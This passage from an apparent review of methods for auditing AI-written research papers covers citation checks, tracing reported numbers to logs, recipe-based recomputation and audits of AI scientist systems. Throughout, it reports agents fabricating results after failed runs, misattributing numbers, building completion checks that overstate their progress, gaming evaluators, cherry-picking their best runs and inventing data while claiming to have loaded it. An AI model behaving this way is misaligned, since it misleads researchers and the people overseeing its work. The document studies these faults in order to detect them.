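Li's team also tested CiteTracer on 957 references that the chairs of two conferences had flagged as fabricated. It classified 97.1% as hallucinated and the rest as "potential", so none passed as real. This is a strong result, but the set includes only fabrications that the chairs noticed, so recall could be lower on well-made chimeric references.

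A detector with 32% precision is still useful, because a person can look up 29 flagged references much faster than 1,000. But a flag alone is not enough evidence to judge the author. A later section explains how to correct the flag count for a whole batch.

### How a model judge assesses support

To check a citation, a model judge needs the claim attributed to the source and some of the source's text. Samsonau's tool uses the full text where it can download it, and gives the model only the sections closest in meaning to the claim. If the model finds no support, the tool narrows the text down to specific sentences and runs the check again. Selecting sections saves a great deal of computation, but the model can miss support in a section that wasn't selected.

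Other systems give the judge only an abstract. *Scientist Crew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) describes a writing system whose citation auditor compares each citing sentence with the abstract and with notes on it. Ordinary code checks that every quotation in the notes appears in the abstract. This prevents invented quotations, but the auditor can still misread a real one.

An abstract would probably not be enough for the running example, since few abstracts mention a training schedule. The judge should then return "cannot tell". If it has to choose between yes and no, it may reject a good citation or guess from the title. But full text is often unavailable. Samsonau estimates that his tool can download the full text of about 30 of the 50 references in a typical paper. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, asked two AI agents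 to find 102 known articles on a weather pattern. The agents found 82 and 79 with a university library login, but only 42 and 15 without it. The test only covered finding articles, but a judge that has to open them faces the same paywalls and blocks on automated access.

Even with the full text, partial support is often hard to judge. Lee (2024) may use a cosine schedule in only some of its experiments, or together with another technique. Whether that supports "Following Lee (2024)" depends on how strictly one reads the sentence. A citation can also overstate the scope of a finding. If Lee found that the schedule helped small image models, the paper does not support a claim that Lee showed it helps neural networks in general, even though the wording is similar.

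Lee may also mention the schedule only in passing and credit it to an earlier paper. Citing Lee is then a secondary citation, and the earlier paper is the one to cite. A judge that looks for matching words will tend to accept the citation to Lee. Al Kalbani's team gave three AI tools the PDFs of all 102 articles and asked them to decide how much each article discussed the weather pattern. The tools identified all 18 articles that discussed it in substance, but they also classified between 40% and 79% of the 84 articles that mentioned it only in passing as substantive.

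### Real citations that do not support the claim

Jeong checked separately whether citations existed and whether they supported the claims in answers that three AI agents gave to open biomedical questions. Of 4,863 citations, about 35 (0.7%) had an identifier that led to no record. A model judge compared the claims with the titles and abstracts of 4,649 cited works and found full support for 37.4%, partial support for 46.7% and no support for 15.9%. In one case, an agent reported that a COVID-19 vaccine was about 91% effective, which was roughly correct, but the identifier it gave belonged to an ophthalmology study.

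The difference between 0.7% and 15.9% is large enough that it would remain even if the judge made many errors. With a second judge from a different developer, the unsupported share was 10.6%. The two judges had a kappa of 0.755 on the 118 citations Jeong used to compare them. Agreement with people was weaker, with a kappa of 0.29 or 0.51 in a small check by non-experts, who flagged fewer citations than the model did. The two models could both be too strict, so their agreement does not prove either right. Jeong therefore treats the 15.9% as dependent on the judge until experts have checked it.

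A fault in preparing the data also affected the first results. For about 11% of citations, the program had extracted a fragment of the reference instead of the claim, so the judge had nothing to assess and by default marked the source as giving no support. Jeong corrected these cases before calculating the final rates. The fault resembles İlter's, where a parsing error also looked like a citation error.

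For comparison with human authors, Samsonau cites a review of 15 studies that put the rate of quotation errors in published papers at 14.5%, with a 95% interval from 10.5% to 18.6%. Most of these were major errors, in which the source did not support the claim, contradicted it or had nothing to do with it. The definitions and fields differ, but the agents in Jeong's study do not seem to have been much worse than human authors at citing sources accurately.

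Nguyen and Bagci tested their citation auditor by changing five citations, in four sentences of a finished paper, so that each pointed to a work that did not support the sentence. One sentence about robust loss functions, for example, now cited a paper on loss correction, a related but different technique. The auditor flagged all five in each of three runs and raised no false alarm on six untouched citations.

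This shows that a model reading abstracts can notice fairly subtle miscitations, but the sample is tiny. An auditor that caught only 55% of such errors would still find all five about one time in twenty, and one that wrongly flagged 39% of good citations would accept all six about as often. The repeated runs show that the verdicts are stable, but they add no new cases. Swapped citations may also be easier to detect than partial support or exaggerated scope, which were not among the planted citation errors.

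### Designing a spot check

A spot check measures directly whether citations support the text, and it can also show how far to trust a model judge. It should sample pairs of one citing sentence and one cited work, so a sentence that cites three works contributes three pairs. The instructions should state whether each work must support the whole sentence or only part of it. Sampling from the reference list instead would give a work cited once the same weight as one cited ten times.

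The organizer numbers all the pairs and picks some with a random number generator, because readers who pick their own tend to choose citations that look suspicious or are easy to check. Errors cluster within papers, so checking a few pairs from each of many papers is more informative than checking many pairs from a few. If readers check 10 pairs in each of 30 papers, and errors within a paper have a correlation of 0.1, the 300 pairs give about as much information as 158 independent ones (300 / (1 + 9 × 0.1)).

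Two people then read each source without seeing each other's answers or the model's, and label it as supporting, partly supporting or not supporting the claim. They should record sources they could not obtain as a separate outcome, since leaving them out would bias the sample toward open-access work. The definition of partial support needs the most care, because in Jeong's data the error rate is 15.9% if partial support counts as acceptable and 62.6% if it does not.

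Raw agreement between the readers can be misleading when most citations are good. If each reader accepts 90 of 100 pairs and rejects 10, they would agree on 82 by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). If they actually agree on 90, kappa is (90 − 82) / (100 − 82), or 0.44, which suggests that the instructions need revising. The readers should discuss their disagreements and settle on final labels, but report the kappa from before the discussion.

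Nguyen and Bagci organized a hand audit of the citations in five machine-written papers. Among 82 citing sentences, the two readers found one that its source supported only in part. Only one of the papers was rated by both readers, so their agreement can't be measured for the other four.

The measured error rate also needs a confidence interval. Suppose the readers check 30 randomly chosen citations and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^30. At p = 9.5% the chance is 5%, so with 95% confidence one can rule out only error rates above about 10%. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same limit when no errors are found. The limit is about 3% for 100 citations and about 1% for 300.

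If the readers find errors, the Wilson interval, which İlter used for his fabrication rate, gives lower and upper limits for the true error rate. Three errors in 30 citations (10%) are compatible with true rates from about 3.5% to 26%. The limits are tighter when the sample covers most of a single paper. If a paper has 40 citations and all those in a random sample of 30 are sound, one can be 95% confident that at most two of the 40 are wrong.

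Random samples work well for checking whether citations support the text, where errors are fairly common, but poorly for checking whether the cited works exist. At a fabrication rate of 0.14%, a sample of 300 references would contain no fabricated ones about 65% of the time. Running a resolver on every reference and having people look at everything it cannot confirm is a more efficient way to check existence.

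### Which citations need a specialist

Any careful reader can see that an ophthalmology study doesn't support a claim about vaccine efficacy, or that a percentage in the text differs from the one in the source. Other cases require knowledge of the field. Someone who works on noisy training data knows that a robust loss function is different from loss correction, but other readers may take the terms as synonyms. In the articles that Al Kalbani's team used, "Spanish plume" can mean a current of dry air or the wider weather pattern around it, so a source can contain the exact phrase and still be about something else.

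Checkers also need a specialist when a source supports a claim only under conditions that the citing sentence leaves out. A trial may have tested the same drug at a different dose or in healthier patients, and a theorem may hold only under assumptions that the new method violates. Secondary citations often need a specialist too, because recognizing which earlier paper introduced the idea takes knowledge of the field.

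General readers can label the clear cases and pass specialists only the pairs that they disagree about or consider partly supported. If partial support is as common as Jeong's judge suggests, specialists could still have to read about half of the citations, so their time will often limit the sample size.

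## Whether reported numbers come from the stated experiment

An auditor who has a system's log and result files can distinguish fabricated numbers, which no run produced, from misattributed ones, which came from a real run but are reported for the wrong experiment, metric or run.

Suppose the paper in the running example reports an average accuracy of 84.2% over three random seeds (starting values for the random choices in training). The figure is fabricated if the system made it up without running the experiment. It is misattributed if the system trained three models, which scored 82.6%, 83.1% and 84.2%, and the paper reports one seed's result as the average. The true average is then 83.3%, and the lead over the baseline is 1.2 points instead of 2.1. The files can be used to correct the misattributed figure but not the fabricated one, and a reader with only the manuscript cannot tell which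 error occurred.

### Invented results after failed runs

Early audits mostly reported fabrication. In *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), eight of the ten sets of results from Claude Code, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used synthetic or placeholder data. The logs showed that when code crashed or a software package was missing, the agent generated simulated results instead of reporting the failure, even when its instructions explicitly forbade fabrication.

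This is the source of the often-quoted figure that about 80% of results are fabricated or invalid. With only ten tasks, the true rate for that agent could be from about 49% to 94%. The figure also combines two problems, fabricated results and invalid experiments. For example, code that runs on made-up data produces real outputs, but the experiment is invalid.

In *MLReplicate*, Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) asked experts to review ten machine-written papers that AI reviewers had accepted. The systems that wrote the papers mostly used older models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini. The experts reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of the evaluations. One of the systems, CycleResearcher, runs no experiments, so any new experimental results in its papers must have been invented. Yet the experts reported fabricated or unsupported claims in only 33% of the evaluations of its papers.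 The sample is tiny, but this suggests that even experts miss many invented results when they have only the manuscript.

### 135 papers on open problems

Later work tested newer agents and kept the files those agents wrote. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to 15 of their own published or forthcoming papers. The topics included quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. The scientists also set the conditions a successful follow-up had to meet.

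Nine AI agents each attempted all 15 problems, with no time limit, and submitted a paper with its code and logs. A model judge, GPT-6 Astra, graded each submission four times on three groups of questions, which covered integrity (for example, whether the numbers traced to the logs), completeness, and the scientist's own standard.

None of the 135 submissions passed all three groups, and only 21 passed the integrity check. Eleven of those came from GPT-6 Astra, six from GPT-5.6 Sol and four from Claude Opus 5.5, while the other six agents had none. A single failed question was enough to fail a submission. If passing 90% of the integrity questions had been enough, the three agents would have had 13, 9 and 9 passes respectively, and the other six would still have had none.

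In the judge's assessment, 85 of the 114 submissions that failed on integrity reported numbers that contradicted the evidence, while only two contained results that were typed into the code but presented as computed. Comparison with the 2025 results suggests that the typical fault had changed, although the agents, tasks and judges were all different.

The agents checked their own work, but often badly. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs and found that in 58 of them the agent had treated a limited check as proof of something broader. In one case, Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of its launch script. It then built its completion check from the same script, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs as complete.

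### Real numbers in the wrong place

An integrity failure can mean that the agent invented a number or that it put a real one in the wrong place. To find out which, Alfaqeeh and colleagues labeled 256 numbers from 18 of these submissions by hand. They excluded 45 that were settings or extraction errors.

| Label | Numbers |
|---|---|
| The files contain the value for the stated result | 158 |
| The files contain the value only for something else | 47 |
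| The files do not contain the value | 6 |

The files therefore contained 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers, or 89%. After correcting for how they had sampled the numbers, the team estimated the share at 81%. In one paper, the error reported for a new method was the standard deviation from a different run. Another paper reported the baseline's score of 0.9992 as the new method's. Others reported a single seed's result as an average, as in the running example.

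This classification has a weakness, because an invented number can match something in a large set of files by chance. One of the 47 numbers was a cost multiplier of 1.57, and its only match was a timer reading of 1.57 seconds. When the team changed real numbers slightly, 88% of the altered values still matched some entry in the files. Most of the 53 unsupported numbers might therefore have had a match even if the agents had invented all of them.

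The 81% is therefore closer to an upper limit on misattribution than to an estimate of it. Chance is unlikely to explain a baseline's score appearing under the new method's name, so misattribution is clearly a problem, but its share is uncertain. The rate of fabrication is just as uncertain, because some of the six missing numbers came from earlier publications and the agent may have calculated others while writing without saving them.

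### Why searching for the value fails

The simplest automatic test searches the result files for the reported value, but a number from the wrong experiment also passes because it is in the files. In the two labeled samples, this test accepted 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers.

Searching a code repository for a paper's numbers does not reliably distinguish real numbers from altered ones, even when labels and nearby words narrow the search. Nguyen and Bagci (2026) tested this in *PaperAnchor* on ten repositories that held between 3,217 and 579,052 values each. Their search found a match for 94.8% of the papers' numbers, and for 91.2% after they changed every decimal number.

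### Matching a number to its context

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter deterministic check that compares the words around a number with the labels in the result files.

1. Extract each number that has a decimal point, percent sign or exponent and at least two significant digits. Record the nearby words or, in a table, the row label, column heading and caption.
2. Find every entry in the result files that rounds to the number. Ignore the manuscript, the agent's notes and large blocks of raw data.
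3. Score each entry by the words it shares with the claim, using the formula: shared words / √(all distinct words in either × words in the claim).
4. Repeat the search for ten decoys, which are the same number with its last digits changed. For 84.2, the decoys run from 83.2 to 85.2 in steps of 0.2, leaving out 84.2 itself.
5. Certify the number if its best score is at least 0.12 and no decoy scores as high.

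In one submission, a reported entropy of 0.8749 bits matched an entry labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits" with a match score of 0.38, and the checker certified the number. In another, a reported result of 0.1000 appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a training setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker did not certify it.

The check can fail in the running example. Suppose the claim has ten relevant words, the third seed's entry has four, and they share "cosine" and "accuracy". The score is 2 / √(12 × 10), or 0.18. If no decoy scores as high, the checker certifies 84.2% from that single seed, because word matching cannot detect that the paper means an average.

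Such errors were uncommon. Of the 85 numbers that the checker certified, people judged 78 traceable, a precision of 92% (95% interval 84% to 97%). The team had fixed the thresholds before labeling any numbers. Most of this precision came from the word score. The decoys reduced coincidental matches, and adding them lowered the share of deliberately altered numbers that the checker certified from 18.9% to 1.3%.

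However, the checker certified only about 23% of the numbers. People judged 57% of the uncertified numbers traceable in one sample and 72% in the other. The checker often missed numbers in sentences that reported several results, or in large grids of similar values. An uncertified number is therefore unchecked, and treating it as false would usually be wrong.

Claude Opus 5.5, used as a judge, saw the same evidence as the human labelers. It recognized 95% of the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the checker. In a test on 129 numbers not used for tuning, 52 were accepted by both methods, and 51 of those were traceable. It makes sense to accept a number when both methods accept it, and to use the model's answers on the rest to decide which ones people should examine first.

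The team then ran the checker on 99 submissions. It certified an average of 76% of the numbers from GPT-6 Astra and 63% from GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8% to 17% from each of the other seven agents. Some of this gap probably reflects how the agents label their files. The checker finds about a third of traceable numbers overall, but if its precision was the same as usual for GPT-6 Astra, it found at least 70% of that agent's traceable numbers. The certified share is therefore not a fair way to rank agents.

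### A second judge

The official judge in these tests was the same model as the best-scoring agent. To see how much the choice of judge mattered, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the submissions for integrity using the same questions. Claude passed 12 of them, while the official judge had passed 6. The two disagreed on eight submissions, of which Claude passed seven.

Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first, Anthropic's second and the open-weight agents last. The second judge was most lenient toward Anthropic's agents, which would fit a preference for its own developer's models, but the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

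Some of the disagreement may also be random. When Lee and colleagues had each judge grade 52 submissions four times, Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same integrity verdict every time for 69% of them, compared with 87% for GPT-6 Astra. In the comparison of 30 submissions, the second judge graded most of them only once. Nobody has settled the disagreements by hand, so it is unclear which judge is more accurate. The ranking of the three groups seems more reliable than the figure of 21 passes.

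### Recomputing each number from a recipe

A checker that has only the finished paper must guess which result each sentence refers to. PaperAnchor avoids this by having the writing agent attach a recipe to each number it adds or changes. The recipe is a few lines of code that calculate the number from the raw data. For the running example, it might look like this:

```python
@source("acc_cosine", means="mean test accuracy (%), cosine schedule, 3 seeds")
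def acc_cosine():
    runs = load("results/cosine.json")
    return 100 * sum(r["accuracy"] for r in runs) / len(runs)
```

An invisible tag after "84.2%" in the manuscript's source links the number to this recipe. A program runs the recipe and applies three rules.

- The result must round to the printed number. If the number has d decimal places, the difference can be at most ½ × 10^(−d).
- The recipe must read at least one file from outside the paper's folder. Every such file must have existed before the writing session and be unchanged since, and none may be a prose note. The agent therefore cannot create a data file to support its number.
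- The recipe must not contain the printed number or call a rounding function.

Here the recipe returns 83.3, which differs from 84.2 by 0.9. The limit is 0.05, so the number fails the check. The program reports the recipe's value with an instruction for the agent to confirm that the recipe matches the sentence and then correct the number, not the recipe. The check uses no AI model and usually takes less than a second.

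Nguyen and Bagci tested the method on mistakes that agents made naturally while revising papers. Two models independently audited 300 numbers the agents had added or changed, and agreed that 13 were wrong. Recomputing from recipes caught 12 of these, while a search for stored values caught one. The recipe check also flagged 24 of the 193 numbers that both models considered correct, so only 12 of these 36 flags marked real errors. More than half of the false alarms came from missing tags, abandoned recipes or recipes that read a prose note, all of which an agent can fix when the program reports them.

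### When the check runs

To find out when such a check is most useful, Nguyen and Bagci planted 138 errors in 24 drafts, up to six in each. Ninety-six of them made the paper's own method look better. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then revised every draft in response to an AI review, under seven arrangements.

| Arrangement | Planted errors left per draft | Writer's turns per draft |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 3.08 | 7.1 |
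| The prompt offers the check as a tool | 2.96 | 6.6 |
| A program refuses edits at random, without checking | 2.71 | 16.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 audits the finished draft | 0.12 | 14.0 |
| The check runs after each edit and reports failures | 0 | 8.7 |
| The check refuses edits that fail | 0 | 19.9 |
| The program fills in each number from its recipe | 0 | 7.8 |

Offering the check to the agent made almost no difference, but running it automatically removed every planted error. Reporting a failed check worked as well as refusing the edit and took fewer than half as many turns. It also worked when a note from the "lead author" told the agent not to weaken the paper's headline results. An AI review would be a poor substitute for the check, because AI reviewers noticed wrong numbers but barely lowered their scores.

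However, every planted error was in a number that already had a correct recipe, which is the easiest case for this method. The zeros show only that agents follow the correction when the recipe is right, and a paper could still contain wrong numbers. The agent also added fewer new numbers when it had to supply recipes, 10 to 13 per draft compared with about 31 without any check. This may make papers more careful, or it may discourage useful analyses.

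### Auditing a finished paper claim by claim

Most existing papers have no recipes. FabScore, a 2026 method whose developers include members of the MLR-Bench team, audits a paper after it is finished. According to Nguyen and Bagci, a coding agent extracts each claim about a result and looks for its source in the paper's repository. If reading the files does not settle the claim, the agent runs the code. In the running example, it would check the 84.2% and the 2.1-point lead separately, so the audit could show which claim fails.

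To compare FabScore's approach with recipes, Nguyen and Bagci gave a similar task to their own audit agents. People recomputed 122 of the 300 sampled numbers and found 16 errors. The recipe check had caught 14 of these, and an audit by Claude Opus 5.5 caught 12. The researchers set the Opus audit's threshold afterwards so that, judged by the models' labels, it raised no more false alarms than the recipe check. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which they simply asked to list wrong numbers, caught four. These auditors only resemble FabScore, which may do better or worse.

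The two best methods missed different errors, and together they caught all 16. The Opus audit overlooked some numbers and accepted small rounding mistakes. The recipe check missed two errors because the recipes for those numbers calculated the wrong quantity.

### Correct calculations of the wrong thing

In one of those two cases, a paper reported 14 data series when the correct count was 12. The number passed because the recipe also returned 14, counting two variants of existing series as separate series. In the running example, a recipe could average accuracy on the validation set, which the system used to choose its settings, instead of the test set. The paper's sentence about test accuracy would then be false even though the calculation was correct. Each recipe includes a short description of what it calculates. The program does not compare this description with the paper's sentence,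 but a person or another model can.

Even the right quantity can come from an unsound experiment. A recipe starts from the stored results, so it could confirm the accuracies in The AI Scientist-v2's workshop paper despite the paper's overlapping data. It also can't show whether rerunning the experiment would give the same results.

Selective reporting can pass the same check. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe InnovationEval, a 2026 study by the research group Epoch AI, in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all. Every reported number could be traced to a real run, but little of the improvement remained once the evaluators removed the disallowed selection.

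## Whether the paper describes the work that was done

A paper can report a real number from the right run and still misdescribe the work. The method section may describe a different algorithm from the one in the code, or the code may have reached its score by breaking the rules of the task. The system may also have run the experiment many times and reported only the best result.

### An audit of 75 papers

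In May 2026, Meng and colleagues at Google published an audit for such faults. They compared their own system, ScientistOne, with four open-source systems, The AI Scientist-v2, AutoResearchClaw, DeepScientist and AI-Researcher. All five used the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each system wrote 15 papers, three on each of five optimization problems from computer systems research, such as copying data between cloud regions at the lowest cost. Each problem comes with an evaluator, a fixed program that scores any proposed solution.

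The audit applies four checks to every paper.

1. Score verification: a model finds the main score in the paper. A program runs the submitted code on the official evaluator and compares the two scores, with an allowance for random variation.
2. Specification violation: five model judges compare the code with the evaluator and the task's rules. The paper fails if at least three of them find a violation, such as hardcoded answers to known test cases.
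3. Reference verification: a program looks up each reference in four databases, and a model examines the near-misses.
4. Method-code alignment: a model judge reads the method section next to the code several times, and the majority verdict counts. The judge should accept omitted details and object only if the paper describes a fundamentally different algorithm.

People reviewed every flagged score, violation and reference and removed the false alarms, but they reviewed only a sample of the verdicts on methods. Nobody searched systematically for faults the checks had missed.

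The team confirmed the reported score in all 12 ScientistOne papers that it could check, 11 of 12 from DeepScientist, 9 from AI-Researcher, and 5 each from AutoResearchClaw and The AI Scientist-v2. It left one of the five problems out of this check because that problem scores the speed of the solution, which depends on the hardware. The method section matched the code in 14 of 15 papers from ScientistOne, 12 from AI-Researcher, 5 each from DeepScientist and The AI Scientist-v2, and 3 from AutoResearchClaw.

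The judges found rule violations in ten papers from The AI Scientist-v2 and one from AI-Researcher. DeepScientist hallucinated 42 of its 201 references, AI-Researcher 21 of 222, and AutoResearchClaw 3 of 196. The AI Scientist-v2 hallucinated none of its 159 references, and ScientistOne none of its 337.

A system that does well on one check may do badly on others. DeepScientist reported its scores almost perfectly, but it had the most hallucinated references, and two-thirds of its papers described a method that the code did not implement.

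### Why papers and code disagreed

AutoResearchClaw writes its code and its paper in separate stages. The agent that writes the paper sees data about the experiments but not the code that solves the problem, so it makes up a plausible algorithm. One of its papers, on scheduling database transactions, describes a system called STAR that avoids slow simulations by using a quick approximation. The code contains no such approximation and runs the full simulator at every step. The reported score was only 3% above the rerun's, which by itself would hardly have raised suspicion.

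In The AI Scientist-v2, the writing stage receives summaries from all four stages of the search and can report a score from a run whose code the system did not submit. This explains four of the system's seven score failures. In one, the submitted code scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39, which came from an ablation. Meng and colleagues call this cherry-picking. But one of the four papers reported a worse score than its code achieved, so some of these errors may have come from carelessness rather than selection.

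A failed score check does not always mean that the reported score was false. Five of AutoResearchClaw's 15 programs crashed when the team ran them alone because they relied on helper files missing from the submission. In another failure, an AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. The system had invented its own measure and used it for both its method and the baseline, so the paper was internally consistent.

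The hallucinated references also had simple causes. DeepScientist was instructed to retrieve citations from databases, but in all 15 writing logs it never called the tools and relied on the model's memory instead. AutoResearchClaw's three hallucinated references were the same entry, a real 2013 paper with the wrong title, which the system copied from a list its developers had supplied. İlter would count that as a metadata error. The two systems with no hallucinated references both took their citations from database results.

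### How much the ranking means

These individual faults are well documented, but the ranking of the systems is less certain because Meng and colleagues built both the audit and the winning system, ScientistOne. ScientistOne checks each claim in its draft against a source and discards solutions flagged for breaking the rules, which is close to what the audit tests. Its high scores show that such checks work against the faults they target, but its papers may still have other faults.

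The AI Scientist-v2 was also a poor match for these problems. Its developers designed it for training neural networks, and the Google team had to rewrite many of its instructions. The team's starter code included a call to the evaluator. The agent copied this call and used it to tune its solutions, which accounts for most of the ten violations.

The team also replaced the step that selects the final code. In all 15 runs, the new step selected a different algorithm from the one described in the paper, and the team did not regenerate the papers. Meng and colleagues therefore advise against comparing this system with the others on rule violations or method-code alignment. They still consider its score results valid, although the change could have affected some of those too.

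### A violation that most judges missed

In one of the five problems, the task is to rearrange a table so that a language model reading it row by row can reuse more of its earlier computation. The system may reorder the table but must keep each value under its own column heading. Solutions from three systems moved values to the wrong columns, which increased repetition and so raised the score. The evaluator counts rows and characters, so it did not detect the error.

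These three solutions used essentially the same trick, but the judges treated them differently. A majority flagged AI-Researcher's, while only two of five judges flagged DeepScientist's and one flagged ScientistOne's. The official count is therefore one violation for AI-Researcher and none for the other two.

Majority voting makes faults that are hard to see even more likely to be missed. If each judge has a 40% chance of noticing a violation, and the judges err independently, at least three of five will notice it only 32% of the time. Flagging a paper whenever any judge objects would catch the violation 92% of the time. But if each judge also wrongly objects to 5% of sound papers, that rule would flag 23% of sound papers, compared with about 0.1% under majority voting. It seems sensible to have a person check any paper that a judge objects to, and to require stronger evidence before recording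 a violation.

Longer searches can make violations more common. In tests of ScientistOne on the table problem, the share of candidate solutions that gamed the score rose from about 0% with four evaluator calls per candidate to about 50% with eight and 70% with twenty. Each setting was run only once, but the increase makes sense because more attempts give the system more chances to find a weakness in the evaluator. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a comparison of coding agents, also found that the highest-scoring runs broke the rules disproportionately often. It recommends auditing runs before ranking them, since choosing by score first tends to select runs that broke the rules.

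### Reporting the best of many runs

Selective reporting can mislead readers even when every reported number is accurate and no rule is broken. Suppose the accuracy in the running example varies between seeds with a standard deviation of one point, and the cosine schedule is no better than the baseline. The best of 5 runs will beat the average by about 1.2 points, and the best of 20 by about 1.9. A system that runs the baseline once and its own method 20 times, then reports only the best of the 20, could therefore show nearly all of the 2.1-point lead without any real improvement.

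In 13 of the 75 audited papers, the reported score differed from the score the code gave for the same measure. Nine of the gaps were under 5%, small enough to be random variation, but in all nine the paper reported the better score. That would happen about once in 500 times if either direction were equally likely.

Luo and colleagues directly tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2 for selection and three related faults. They invented a task, classifying strings of colored shapes by a hidden rule, so that the systems could not have seen the data in training.

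To test for post hoc selection, researchers examined the component that decides which experiment the system continues or reports. They gave it five candidates that training, validation and test scores all ranked in the same order, and then the same five with the test scores reversed. A selector that ignored test scores, as it should, would choose the same candidate both times. The AI Scientist-v2 chose the candidate with the best training and validation scores 82% of the time in the first case but 31.5% in the second. The share of choices going to the candidate with the worst training and validation scores rose from 0% to 49%. Agent Laboratory showed a weaker form of the same bias.

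This shows that both systems use test scores to choose candidates, but not how much this improves their published results. The reversed scores are also artificial, and a careful person might distrust a candidate that scored well in validation but terribly on the test.

The systems had to choose four of 20 datasets as benchmarks. When The AI Scientist-v2 could see the best known score on each dataset, 47% of its choices came from the easiest fifth, compared with 18% when it could not. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of runs, whatever their difficulty. Choosing by list order is less biased, but it is no better justified.

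To test for data leakage, Luo and colleagues secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A system that never saw those labels should score no more than about 80% or 70%. Neither of the two systems tested used the test labels in training, but The AI Scientist-v2 reported scores between 97% and 100% in four of 20 runs. The code showed that it had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or its own data, and it did not always disclose this in its papers.

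On the last fault, metric misuse, the researchers found arbitrary choices but no sign that the systems picked whichever metric made their results look better. Agent Laboratory, for example, reported only the shape-based metric in all 20 runs whose instructions listed it first, even when the other metric was more favorable.

The agents in InnovationEval, the Epoch AI study by Owen (2026), seem to have known that they were selecting their best runs. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report signs of this in the agents' transcripts, which makes the transcripts much better evidence of what the agents did than the write-ups are.

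### Inventing data to finish a task

An agent can also misreport its work because the task cannot be done as stated. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) contains 33 scenarios in which the only correct response is to stop and explain the problem. Seven language models attempted each one, and people graded the 231 runs against checklists prepared in advance. They found misconduct in 15.6% of runs, and either misconduct or less serious flaws in 34.2%.

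In one scenario, the data file contained column headings but no data. Claude 4.6 Sonnet reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows, gave a bearing temperature of 62.3°C and issued a maintenance schedule for four machines that did not exist. All seven models generated data in the missing-data scenarios and differed only in whether they disclosed this.

When Yang and colleagues removed the instructions that pressed the models to finish, undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% to 3.2%, but the models made up data just as often as before. The pressure seems to have affected disclosure more than fabrication itself. The drop is still useful, because a reader can discount results that a paper describes as synthetic.

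Every scenario makes honest completion impossible, so the 34.2% does not estimate how often ordinary papers misreport. The rate also varies greatly by type of fault. The scenarios that gave models an incentive to look at test data or pick a favorable metric produced no faults, which agrees with Luo and colleagues' findings. But a model that avoids these faults may not prevent post hoc selection, because the design of a research system can build it in, for example by having the search always keep the version with the best test score.

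Some runs also show why an auditor should read the agent's working notes. In a scenario about advertising, a company set its budget as a fixed share of the previous month's sales, so a simple regression could not separate the effect of advertising on sales from the effect of sales on advertising. Gemini 3.1 Pro noted a possible way around this in a code comment, but then ran an ordinary regression anyway and reported a return of about 1,099%.

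### What the logs can settle

A model judge that has the paper, code and logs can compare the described algorithm with the code, the code with the rules, and the reported results with the list of runs. Luo and colleagues tested how well this works on 200 projects for each of their four faults. Half of the projects had the fault, which the researchers had inserted in some cases.

| Fault | Accuracy, paper only | Accuracy, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
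|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark selection | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Post hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |

Detection of data leakage improved the most, probably because the code shows how the system split the data. Given all the files, the judge found 78% of the faults overall but also flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one project in ten had a given fault, about 22% of the flags would be correct. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and fairly small model, so current models may do much better.

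The agent's own commentary in the log is less reliable than the results recorded there. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) scored the records of 119 agent runs, including eight in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. In those eight runs, only 16% of the experiments that agents interpreted as improvements had beaten the run's best result. Later experiments built on 91% of these supposed improvements. A judge that relies on the agent's summary of its progress would repeat such errors in the audit.

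### What missing runs hide

Suppose one system trains 20 models, deletes the 19 worse runs, and submits the code, log and result file for the best one. Another system trains a single model and submits the same kinds of files. The two submissions can look alike, and then no human or machine judge can tell from them which result was the best of 20.

*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* shows how often missing records prevent an audit from reaching a verdict. It describes a research system called Xcientist and compares it with three others on three research tasks. The audit checks whether cited evidence supports the idea, whether the tested code implements the idea, and whether the experiments support the conclusion. It labels each claim as supported, drifted (a confirmed mismatch) or unverifiable.

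The audit checked whether the tested code implemented the described idea. Of 114 claims from the three comparison systems, it confirmed only two mismatches but could not decide 86 claims, or 75%. Of 122 claims from Xcientist, it confirmed one mismatch and could not decide 7. Xcientist's developers ran this audit themselves, and a longer one might have settled more claims, but the difference in record-keeping is large.

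The study's headline measure, the claim drift rate, counts both mismatches and unverifiable claims, so one comparison system reached 100% on two tasks with no confirmed mismatches. That figure is a fair measure of how hard the system is to audit, but a reader could easily mistake it for a rate of false claims. Meng and colleagues' method check has no option for unverifiable cases, so its judge must choose between aligned and misaligned even when the files are insufficient.

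Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require complete logs and code with machine-written papers. This would help only if the logs are complete, so it would be safer for the computing platform to record every run than to rely on the agent to do so.

Without such a record, testing the result on data that no run has used can still reveal some of the inflation. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, the agents' gains shrank by two-thirds on data from a later year than the one they had tuned on. Some of that drop may be due to changes in conditions between the two years rather than to selection and tuning.

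### When a simplification misleads

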